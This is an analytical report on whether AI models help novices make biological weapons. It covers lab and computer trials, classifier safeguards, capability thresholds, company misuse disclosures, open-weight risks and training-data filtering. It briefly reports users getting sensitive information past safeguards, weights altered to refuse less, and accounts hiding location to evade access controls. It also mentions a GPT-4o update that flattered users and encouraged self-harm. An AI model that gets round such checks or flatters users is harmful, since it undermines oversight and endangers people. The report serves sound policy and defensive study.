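In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which separates the two causes for one task, assembling DNA. They re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Before any practical work, participants had to decide at a computer what to use and how to proceed. The original paper had counted 56 of the 60 people who got as far as requesting materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, so most of the failures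 looked like failures of manual skill.

The notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested a wide selection that happened to include the right items, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 33 used a correct selection in their last attempt, and four of those chose an approach that could not work. So 29 people began the practical stage with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded, compared with 21 per cent on the original count.

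Hong and colleagues had noticed that models often gave wrong answers on this task. The reanalysis found that, of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a plan that would have failed no matter who carried it out, so their results are not evidence about manual skill. The other 17 had a sound plan and still failed. Written knowledge and manual skill were both barriers, but on this task written knowledge stopped more people.

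The 41 per cent is probably an upper limit, because people who worked out a correct plan despite poor advice were likely to be more careful than the rest and may also have been better at the practical work. If good advice had given all 60 a workable plan and 41 per cent had succeeded, about 25 people would have finished instead of 12, though the true number would probably have been lower. Even doubling the number who finished this task would have led to a smaller rise in the number who completed the whole sequence, because fewer than one in five of the AI group produced the virus.

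Rodriguez and colleagues report that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. They expect that future trials could find more uplift. This prediction is reasonable, but it comes from checking the models' advice at a computer, and nobody yet knows what a novice would do with the better advice in the laboratory. SecureBio had already taken a side in the debate over tacit knowledge, but the notebook counts do not depend on its opinion.

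### Novices at a computer

If AI helps by supplying written knowledge, it should help more with work done entirely on a computer, or "in silico". Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 novices and eight sets of biology problems relevant to security. Ten came from fields such as English and philosophy, and answered written questions with and without AI in turn. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them usually did one long task, either with AI or without it. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

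Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone, with a 95 per cent interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The bottom of that interval is almost equal to the top of the laboratory trial's range for a typical task. Both studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so newer models cannot account for the difference. The comparison is loose, however, because one study measured accuracy on questions and the other measured finished laboratory work, and some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had experience testing or prompting AI models.

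A ratio also doesn't show how low both figures are. According to *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post about the study, accuracy rose from about 5 per cent to about 17 per cent, so people with AI still got most answers wrong. Answers that are right about one time in six are of little use to someone who needs every step of a long procedure to be right, but they might be quite useful to someone who can check them.

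Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that both groups attempted. Scale AI, the company that led the work, concludes that hours with a model can in some cases approximate years of study. The comparison favours the novices, because they had ample time, while the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The result shows that a novice with AI can produce expert-level answers to some questions, but not that the novice has acquired an expert's ability to recognise a bad answer or handle an unfamiliar question.

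The models working alone often scored higher than novices working with them, which suggests that AI could help novices more even if the models do not improve. Some participants evidently failed to ask for what the model could give, or overruled it when it was right. People may learn to use the models better, as they did with search engines, and software may do more of the prompting for them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

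The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that AI makes a non-expert almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute also reported that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that models gave better troubleshooting advice than people with doctorates.

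These results conflict with the Active Site trial less than they seem to. The fivefold figure is for writing a plan, and is close to what Zhang and colleagues found for other work on paper. The statement that novices can succeed with AI would be evidence of uplift only if similar novices failed without it, and some people in both groups of the Active Site trial succeeded. However, the institute's findings suggest that an average over 77 people, many of them hesitant users, could hide substantial help to a few.

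### Models released since the trial

All of these human studies tested models that are now well over a year old. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early December 2026, and the evidence about newer models comes from tests of the models alone, without human users.

Models perform strongly but unevenly on these tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes OpenAI's latest model as highly capable across its biology benchmarks, with mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump. Benchmarks that models have largely mastered can't measure much further progress, which is one reason developers are building tests closer to daily laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks in which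 a model has to interpret raw experimental data. It notes that older tests use images and charts selected for scientific papers, and so may leave out the ambiguous and failed results that are common in everyday lab work.

Deciding what to do after an unclear result is harder still. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real decisions from drug discovery and genomics and asked each agent which experiment should come next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the marking criteria. They interpreted past experiments well but seldom chose the right next one, even though a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge.

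This is close to the expert judgement that Jia and colleagues accept is a real barrier to beginners. A novice with a 2026 model would get more accurate facts than the trial's participants did, but perhaps not a mentor's sense of what to try next. The result has limits as evidence about misuse. The marking rewarded agreement with one laboratory's decisions, so a sensible alternative could have lost marks. Research into new medicines also requires more original choices than repeating established work.

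### Viruses designed with AI

The best-known biological result of 2026 involved experts using AI design tools, so it provides little evidence about whether chatbots help novices. Researchers used AI to generate complete genetic sequences for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, in an experiment released as a preprint in September 2025 and published in *Science* in August 2026. According to Schneier (2026), in *AI Is Learning to Write Genetic Code*, they made and tested 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. Some attacked bacteria more effectively than the natural virus the work was based on. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

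Designing a whole working genome is harder than designing one gene because many parts must work together. Scientific American quotes Brian Hie, a co-author at Stanford, as saying that the researchers wanted the model to generate the entire genome and "didn't add anything" to it. The success rate of about 6 per cent is far higher than random changes would probably achieve. This is good evidence that a design tool can propose a complete, working virus.

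*Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026), a post by a blogger with an academic background in bacteriophages, disputes how new the viruses were. It compares the work to training a model on many copies of one famous poem and then giving it the opening line. If the model returns a variation on that poem, it has shown that it knows the poem, and its makers should not announce that it can write poetry. On this view, calling the viruses "novel" overstates the result, because the model produced variants of a virus it had in effect been shown. The objection doesn't dispute that the viruses worked, but it does bear on how far the method would extend to a virus with few close relatives to learn from, which the experiment leaves open. The blogger still wants researchers to stop this line of work before it goes further.

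The experiment involved no virus that infects people, animals or plants. *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* (Wong and Tee, 2026) also points out that before a sequence on a computer could become a threat, someone has to make it physically, assemble it correctly and test it. In this experiment, specialists did that work. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University who works on biosecurity, told Scientific American that scientists should be "very cautious" about extending the work to viruses of more complex organisms. He also raised the possibility that AI agents could one day coach non-experts through biological design, which would combine the two kinds of risk.

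### What each side can take from the evidence

The Active Site trial supports the sceptics' central claim, at least for mid-2025. About 94 per cent of participants failed to complete the core sequence, even though all had a working laboratory and free materials, and half had unfiltered models. A real attacker would have to obtain these resources and then face the later stages of the work. The experts who predicted large benefits from AI were wrong, and some of them revised their views. Of the 65 forecasters whom Parry and colleagues questioned again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent.

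But the same data count against the argument that novices need a mentor. More than half of the internet group learned to keep human cells alive with no teacher and no AI, although Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from others. Five people went on to complete the entire sequence, also without a teacher or AI. These results fit Jia and colleagues' view that routine laboratory skills are learnable. The sceptics' argument therefore depends more on the later stages of a weapons project, which no trial has examined.

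The fourfold gain at the computer and the reanalysis of the failures support the case for safeguards on models. Together they suggest that correct answers help novices considerably, and that AI's mistakes were part of what protected the public in 2025. Those mistakes may not continue. However, no published laboratory trial has shown AI greatly increasing the number of novices who succeed. Because the trial ran with classifiers off, it also gives a rough upper limit on what those classifiers could have achieved against beginners at that time. A perfect filter would have removed help that multiplied the success rate on a typical task by perhaps 1.4. The case for strong filters now depends on later models having become more useful than that, which is likely but has not been measured.

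Given this uncertainty, Righetti favors building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good classifiers take months to develop and their errors take time to correct. He thinks it may be tolerable to run a model at somewhat higher risk for a few months if its developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards. This reasoning does not apply to a release that nobody can reverse.

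Neither side has laboratory evidence about trained biologists, who may matter most. They already have many of the skills that the novices lacked, so AI might help them by filling a few specific gaps, but the novice trials do not show how much this would help. Righetti wants researchers to begin testing teams of experts, but acknowledges that this will be harder because there are fewer experts to recruit and success at original work is difficult to define.

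Repeating the novice trial would be easier, and he proposes doing so every six months. He reports that the first trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as a major benchmark, and that skilled staff are harder to find than money. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7 per cent of the AI group to complete the core sequence if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 per cent in 2030. They also said that if 25 per cent succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, their median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak would rise to 0.7 per cent. A repeat could include a third group using the same models with the classifiers switched on, to measure directly how much of the help the safeguards take away.

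## Filtering what a model will answer

AI companies built filters without waiting for a laboratory trial to show large uplift. On the most heavily protected chatbots, a question about biology now goes through several safeguards before the user gets an answer, each meant to catch something the others might miss.

### A request and its checks

A chatbot may refuse a request for help with a biological weapon. During training, developers give the model examples of requests it should turn down and reward it for doing so. They rely on this training to catch requests from people who more or less state what they want. But they also train the same model to be as helpful as possible, so they add checks that don't have to balance these two goals.

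A classifier, usually a smaller AI model, is meant to catch dangerous exchanges that the main model fails to refuse. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company built the classifier for Claude Fable 5, a model it released to the public in June 2026. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separate permitted from restricted content. They produce training examples from these rules, train the classifier on them and test the result. If the rules prove too broad or too narrow, staff can rewrite them and retrain the classifier within weeks.

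When Fable 5's classifier blocks a question, the system passes it to Opus 5, another Anthropic model that is less capable in biology. Anthropic calls this a fallback. A student with an innocent question usually still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one, and a malicious user gets less help than Fable 5 could have given.

Refusals and classifiers work during a conversation, while companies monitor accounts over a longer period to find patterns that no single message reveals. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that the company removes users who persistently try to defeat its safeguards.

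People review cases that the software cannot resolve. Anthropic's page *Threat Intelligence* describes a team that receives leads from automated tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Its investigators examine what a user was doing, try to identify the user, ban the accounts involved and share their findings with the people who improve the safeguards. They can consider context that a classifier lacks, such as who employs the user and whether a project's stated purpose makes sense.

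Some scientists need the answers that these safeguards withhold. To make a live vaccine, they have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Companies therefore offer vetted users a less restricted service. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply for Mythos through a verification programme. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, which reviews their biosafety and security controls before admitting them.

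When developers vet users, they decide what a model will answer based on who is asking as well as what is asked. In 2025 Anthropic said that it checked by hand whether an applicant's organisation was legitimate, followed its policies and kept information secure. These are sensible tests of an institution, but they reveal less about the individuals who work there. They would probably have cleared Bruce Ivins, the government biologist whom American investigators blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters. They may also favour well-known universities over small laboratories in poorer countries, which have more trouble proving their legitimacy to an American company.

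Testers have got past safeguards of this kind, and companies have repaired weaknesses that they reported.

### When companies switch the safeguards on

Strict filters frustrate customers, so companies need a way to decide which models require them. The leading developers have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make stronger protection necessary. A company tests each new model, decides whether it has crossed a threshold, and usually explains the decision in a system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

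Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns better-resourced groups that might use AI to develop novel weapons that could do far more damage. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, has levels named High and Critical. In biology, these correspond roughly to helping a novice create a known threat and helping an expert create a dangerous new one. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", and the company runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

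Companies have tended to add safeguards before they could show that a model was dangerous enough to need them. Anthropic introduced stronger protections with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because its tests could no longer rule out this level of danger. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent two months later, and in August 2025 Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning threshold. As Guerra and other advocates of early defences want, this approach requires a company to have good evidence that a model is safe before leaving the filters off. It will sometimes restrict a model that would have done no harm.

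By 2026, the harder question was whether models had crossed the higher threshold, CB-2. In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It acknowledged that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also classifies Opus 5, which answers the questions that Fable 5 does not, as a CB-1 model, so Opus 5 needs its own safeguards.

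Anthropic reached the same conclusion about its latest model in November 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to complete demanding scientific projects with the model's help. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it; the equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Yet no team's report with this or an earlier model has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found that the model often overestimated the originality of its ideas and misjudged which technical details mattered.

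This exercise addresses what AI does for trained biologists more directly than the novice trials do. It suggests that AI saves experts a great deal of time on reading and analysis but does not yet provide reliable judgement. The exercise tested plans, not laboratory work, so it does not show how much of the saved time would matter to a weapons project.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what result would have changed its mind. He doubts that the method would detect when a model does cross the threshold. Failing to fix a cutoff in advance is a serious weakness in any threshold that a company applies to its own products, because a company under commercial pressure can decide each time that a higher score is still not high enough. Anthropic also revised the definition of the higher threshold in 2026 (*Risk Report*, 2026).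 A definition may need revision as understanding improves, but revising it makes it harder for outsiders to compare one decision with the last.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to the company's *Safety overview* (2026). SecureBio tested the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on biology and found high capability but no distinct jump.

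### Dangerous requests missed, innocent ones refused

A classifier can miss a dangerous request (a false negative) or block an innocent one (a false positive). The makers of a given classifier can reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. They can reduce both by building a better classifier, but that takes time.

In 2025 Anthropic tried to keep the restrictions narrow, and Kaplan told Time that the company wanted to target the most harmful misuses rather than block every one. A year later it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) drew attention to the refusals the day after the launch. Anthropic had expected legitimate users to be frustrated, but argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks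 or months for everyone, including the many people who wanted it for other subjects.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. That average covers all users and all restricted topics, so it is a poor guide to how often biologists trigger the safeguards. If one user in 50 asks about biology, for example, blocking all of their sessions would affect only about 2 per cent of the total.

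In August 2026, Anthropic reported that, after consulting experts and retraining the classifier, it had cut biology-related fallbacks to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. Most of the improvement was in everyday questions about health, clinical work and education. Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". OpenAI also accepts that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers.

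Anthropic gave no matching figure for the dangerous requests that the new classifier misses. It reported only that the classifier still generally blocks harmful material and research with both peaceful and hostile uses. A company can measure misses on its own test questions, but it cannot count the ones it fails to notice among real users. The public therefore knows much more about how much inconvenience these filters cause than about how much danger they prevent.

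Even an excellent classifier would flag far more innocent conversations than dangerous ones, because so few people want a biological weapon. Suppose a company's users have 10 million conversations about biology in a month, and 100 of them are with people who want a weapon. Suppose also that the classifier flags 95 per cent of the dangerous conversations and only 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would then flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 innocent ones. Fewer than one in 1,000 of the flagged conversations would be dangerous, although the classifier would classify 99 per cent of all conversations correctly.

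Catching the five dangerous conversations that the filter still misses would barely change the odds that a flagged conversation is dangerous. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1 per cent would raise those odds to about 1 in 100, which is why so much of the engineering effort goes into recognising innocent questions.

Human review also improves the odds that a flagged conversation is dangerous, provided the reviewers make different mistakes from the classifier. If they correctly clear 99 per cent of the 100,000 innocent conversations and recognise 90 per cent of the 95 dangerous ones, about 1,000 innocent and 86 dangerous conversations remain. One in 13 is now dangerous, but the reviewers have missed nine or ten others. At five minutes per conversation, the work would take about 50 full-time staff.

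How a company treats a flagged user should depend on how likely the flag is to be correct. Sending a question to a weaker model does an innocent person little harm, so it may be justified even if only one flag in 1,000 is correct. Closing an account or calling the police requires much stronger evidence.

The same figures help explain why reasonable people disagree about filters. In the example, the classifier inconveniences about 1,000 innocent users for every dangerous one it stops. That is easy to accept if the dangerous user might otherwise have started a pandemic, but much harder if that user would almost certainly have failed in the laboratory and some of the innocent users were developing vaccines.

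### What Anthropic and Google disclosed

In September 2026 two companies published findings from their monitoring. Google disclosed one incident, in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to NTI's summary of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases between December 2025 and August 2026 that could have supported weapons development. Three concerned research on dangerous viruses and two concerned toxins. All involved working scientists and accounts that concealed who or where their users were. None involved the company's Fable or Mythos models. In such cases, Claude's help ranged from tidying documents to real research assistance. One user asked for help with a grant application for dual-use virus research, and Anthropic states that its classifiers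 did not block the request and that Claude answered it.

Anthropic does not allege that any of these scientists meant harm. It presents the cases as evidence that institutions linked to worrying states are getting round its access controls to use Claude for dual-use research, not that an attack is imminent. It withheld the names of the countries and institutions, partly to protect people who may be innocent, so outsiders cannot check its interpretation. The New York Times quoted Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, as saying a military institution's work to enhance a pathogen was concerning, but that the company did not know whether it was meant for a weapon. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who oversaw a review of biosecurity preparedness under President Obama, read Anthropic's report before publication and thought its findings supported fears that bad actors were covertly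 seeking help from advanced AI.

Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts. Consistent with the base-rate example, most were ordinary civilian science, even though investigators had already narrowed the search to the institutions that worried them most.

The rest are hard to tell apart because, as Nathan Paxton of NTI wrote, use of a biological tool is almost no evidence of intent. He explains that Anthropic tried to infer intent from how dangerous the pathogen was, how capable the model was, and the user's country, institution and attempts to hide. NTI is right to regard these signs as limited. Concealment, for example, is weaker evidence than it looks, because a scientist in a country where Anthropic offers no service has to hide their location to use Claude even for harmless work.

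The user may not know the purpose either. Anthropic points out that most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A company that asked one of them about the purpose of the work would have received a sincere but misleading answer.

From these cases Anthropic concludes that a classifier alone cannot permit the benefits of advanced biology while preventing the harms, because the same technical question can serve either. It wants companies to filter the most dangerous material, give vetted users access to the rest, and keep enough data to investigate misuse. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) highlights Anthropic's call for "account and institutional signals" that would show whether a user is legitimate. The argument is sound within its limits, but it also suits Anthropic, which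 would gain more say over who may use its best models and more reason to retain customers' data.

The people in the five cases Anthropic disclosed were already skilled. In contrast, a survey of more than 100 national security experts, reported by Bettelheim and Owens, found that they thought AI's chief danger was lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and states. Novices may still be dangerous, since Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and a beginner whose request fails at once is not very notable. But the cases show that safeguards designed mainly to stop novices are now dealing with skilled users, and the help that is useful to them looks much like ordinary science.

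### Whether filters act on the right barrier

Sceptics object that a filter acts on written knowledge, only one of the five barriers. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right that would-be attackers mostly lack hands-on and organisational skill, a refusal protects the barrier that matters least. It also does nothing about motive. Paxton argues that a state's intentions come from its wider strategy and its view of its rivals rather than from daily laboratory work, and a chatbot's refusal is unlikely to change them.

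The objection that filters protect only written knowledge is strongest when a model would just repeat what a library contains. It is weaker when the model can diagnose a failed experiment or advise on what to do next, as a mentor would. To the extent that AI can replace a mentor, a filter that withholds such advice also helps to preserve the skill barrier.

Advocates of filters add that safeguards can be useful even if they don't make a weapon impossible to build, because they can slow a project, make it easier to detect, and deter people from trying. Anthropic's cases contain some evidence for each effect, though it is better for some than for others.

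In one case, the classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models left a researcher working with its weakest ones. Anthropic estimates that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help, and much less of it than a better model would have given. This is consistent with the classifiers slowing the project, but the estimate is Anthropic's own, and nobody can observe how the research would have gone with full access.

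The evidence for detection is better. In another case, a classifier blocked a request, and the staff who investigated it found a much larger group of users, which the company reported to other AI developers and to governments. A refusal alone would have withheld one answer from one person. Detection may matter most against lone attackers, because someone who has kept a plan from everyone else reveals it to the company by asking its chatbot for help, which wouldn't happen if they consulted a book. The drawback is that the company must keep and sometimes read records of what its customers ask, though nearly all of them have done nothing wrong.

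Deterrence is the least certain benefit. Some people may avoid a chatbot because they know the company is watching, though there is no way to count them. But the operator in that same case regained access within days of a ban. Losing an account is a mild punishment that will not deter a determined group unless the company can keep its members out or a government takes over the case.

Few supporters of filters propose to rely on them alone. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) places safeguards for general-purpose models within a wider programme of prevention that also covers biological data, specialised design tools and checks on DNA orders. A filter protects only the service a company applies it to. A user refused by one company loses only a little time if a competitor with looser rules offers equally good help. If that help comes from an open-weight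 model, no company can refuse the request or notice it.

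## Withholding model weights and training data

A company's filters and account bans cannot stop someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine, because the developer never sees their questions. Developers can publish a classifier alongside the weights, but users do not have to run it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. A model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights, so downloaded copies keep it. But users can alter the weights, and thousands of models modified to refuse less are already in circulation.

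Developers also cannot recall model weights once they have released them. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, learned from outside testers that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and went back to the old one. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, because it has no control over their copies. Licence terms offer little protection either. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its open models, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports allegations that people used them for military purposes anyway.

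### How far behind open models are

The best open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which collects the research group's estimates, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, compared with about three in an October 2025 estimate. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. The private tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar problems. None of these figures is specific to biology.

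Even with a ten-month lag, open models would have matched the general ability of Claude Opus 4 by March 2026. Opus 4 was the first model to which Anthropic applied its stronger biology protections. The Active Site trial used models from mid-2025 with their classifiers off, so it is some guide to how much a downloaded model can help a beginner. It found little benefit, but today's open models are better than the ones it tested.

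Many of the leading open models are Chinese. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large firms were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* reported that Cursor's maker built one of its products on the Chinese model Kimi, while Airbnb said that it relied overwhelmingly on American models. The chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models instead.

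The chairs' inquiry was about national, economic and cyber security. Their remedy would do little to reduce the risk of biological weapons, because an attacker can download an American open model as easily as a Chinese one. That risk depends on what biological knowledge a model contains and whether anyone can download it.

### Withholding, staging and guarding weights

The most direct proposal is that developers should not publish the weights of any model above a set level of biological capability. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend federal rules for models that exceed thresholds of computing power and biological capability. Someone then has to test whether each model exceeds the capability threshold, which is harder for an open model because the developer has to consider how other people could modify it. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose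 developer had reported testing it with such modifications in mind before release.

Withholding also requires every developer near the frontier to cooperate, because a single company that publishes a capable model makes the others' restraint much less useful. Small models keep improving, which also weakens any threshold based on computing power. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

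A developer can also release a model in stages. *Beyond the Binary* would keep open release for most systems, but would allow only credentialed researchers to download the weights of a model that is both above the safety threshold and useful to science. Staging gives the developer a chance to notice unexpected uses and change its plans. It works less well against deliberate misuse, because an attacker can wait for the final stage, and any researcher who has downloaded the weights can leak them. Developers could instead keep part of the model on their own servers. This slows the model down, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how well the hidden part of a large model would stay hidden.

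Closed models need protection from theft, since a thief would have the same access as someone who downloads an open model. The developer has to limit which staff can reach the weights, and any cloud company that stores them has to be equally careful. A government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself and may already have scientists who need the help less. If a thief posted the weights online, lone actors could get them too, and the developer could not get them back.

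A competitor can copy much of a model's ability without stealing its weights or training data, through distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate the stronger model's answers. The two House committees opened their investigation in April 2026 amid concern that Chinese companies were doing this without permission, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns* reports the chairs' warning that such copies may lack the original's safeguards. Filters on the original should help a little, because a student model cannot imitate answers the original never gave, but the student could still gain the original's general scientific ability.

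### Leaving hazardous material out of training

Developers could publish a model more safely if it had never learned the hazardous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known test of this idea. Researchers from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford trained several language models of the same design from scratch, some of them on filtered text. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

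The filter that used the least computing removed documents containing suspect terms, which made up about 8 per cent of documents in the main stage of training. In a second version, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing as training the model did.

The team then tested the models on biology questions that stand in for weapons knowledge without being dangerous. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. So the team left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also used a format in which the model never saw the options together.

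In that harder format, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of deliberate retraining, more than ten times as many as the best earlier methods did. Those methods try to suppress knowledge after a model has learned it and seem to leave much of it in place, whereas a filtered model has much less for retraining to recover.

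O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small, handled only text and could not compete with other open models of similar size. The questions measured factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker would need. Someone more determined or inventive than the testers might have more success against the protection, and even 10,000 steps of retraining does not take much computing. The team expects assembling good retraining data to be the greater obstacle, since the harmless stand-in dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make.

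A filtered model can also still use a hazardous document that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this adds little risk, because a person who can find the document can read it without the model. That argument is weaker for beginners, who may not understand the document. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, both groups of novices could search the internet, but those who also had AI were about four times as accurate. Those models were unfiltered, so the comparison is only suggestive.

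Two newer studies improve on the method, using medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents, which keeps more of the useful text around them. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and showed no noticeable loss in biology. Filtering had a stronger effect on larger models.

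In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) supplemented filtering by repeatedly pushing the model away from the unwanted subject during training. At 1 billion parameters, restoring the medical knowledge took more than 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone.

These results make filtering the most promising safeguard for open language models, but no one has shown that it works on a leading one. The largest model in these experiments is many times smaller than the best open models, and a more capable model might infer some of the removed information from the harmless material that remained. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question and cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or what method they used, so outsiders cannot easily tell why one attempt succeeds and another fails.

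Filtering training data requires the developer's cooperation at the start of an expensive training run. The developer may discover a mistake only at the end, when correcting it could mean restarting the run. Filtering also does nothing about models that are already public. A developer that filters too broadly will lose customers in biology to one that does not filter.

### Biological design tools

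Proposals designed for chatbots are poorly suited to biological design tools. Most of these tools are open, and many come from university laboratories, whose scientists expect to share their work. The tools are also much smaller than leading chatbots, so other groups can train their own versions. If one laboratory withholds its weights, another may soon train a similar tool on the same public data.

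AI tools for biology have considerable benefits. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (2025), a review from the University of Birmingham, describes tools that predict the shapes of proteins, help design medicines and may help fight antibiotic resistance. The developers of two protein tools, AlphaFold and Rosetta, won a Nobel Prize. There is less evidence of danger. The review found that experts disagreed over whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen, and it identified no published test of how far design tools could help someone misuse biology. Researchers have since used AI to design viruses that infect bacteria, which shows that the tools have advanced but doesn't resolve how dangerous they are.

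Developers of some well-known design tools have left data on certain viruses out of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues tested this approach in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026). They trained protein models of several sizes, with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins but left their other abilities largely intact. As with chatbots, the effect was greater in larger models.

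The researchers found that the protection did not last, because someone with the relevant data and a modest computing budget could restore the lost ability. They tested one family of models, trained each version only once, and measured predictions, which fall some way short of the ability to cause harm. Even so, the result seriously weakens the case for relying on filtering alone in small open tools. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that controlling access to the models or the data may also be necessary.

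Developers can release a design tool's weights openly, limit downloads to vetted researchers, or offer the tool only as a closed service. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends matching the level of access to a user's demonstrated need. It also warns that when a chatbot can operate design tools or laboratory equipment, safeguards need to cover the whole system, not just the chatbot. A closed service at least lets its operator see who is using the tool, but a university group that runs one has to keep paying for servers and for staff to vet users, long after the research grant has ended.

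### Restricting access to datasets

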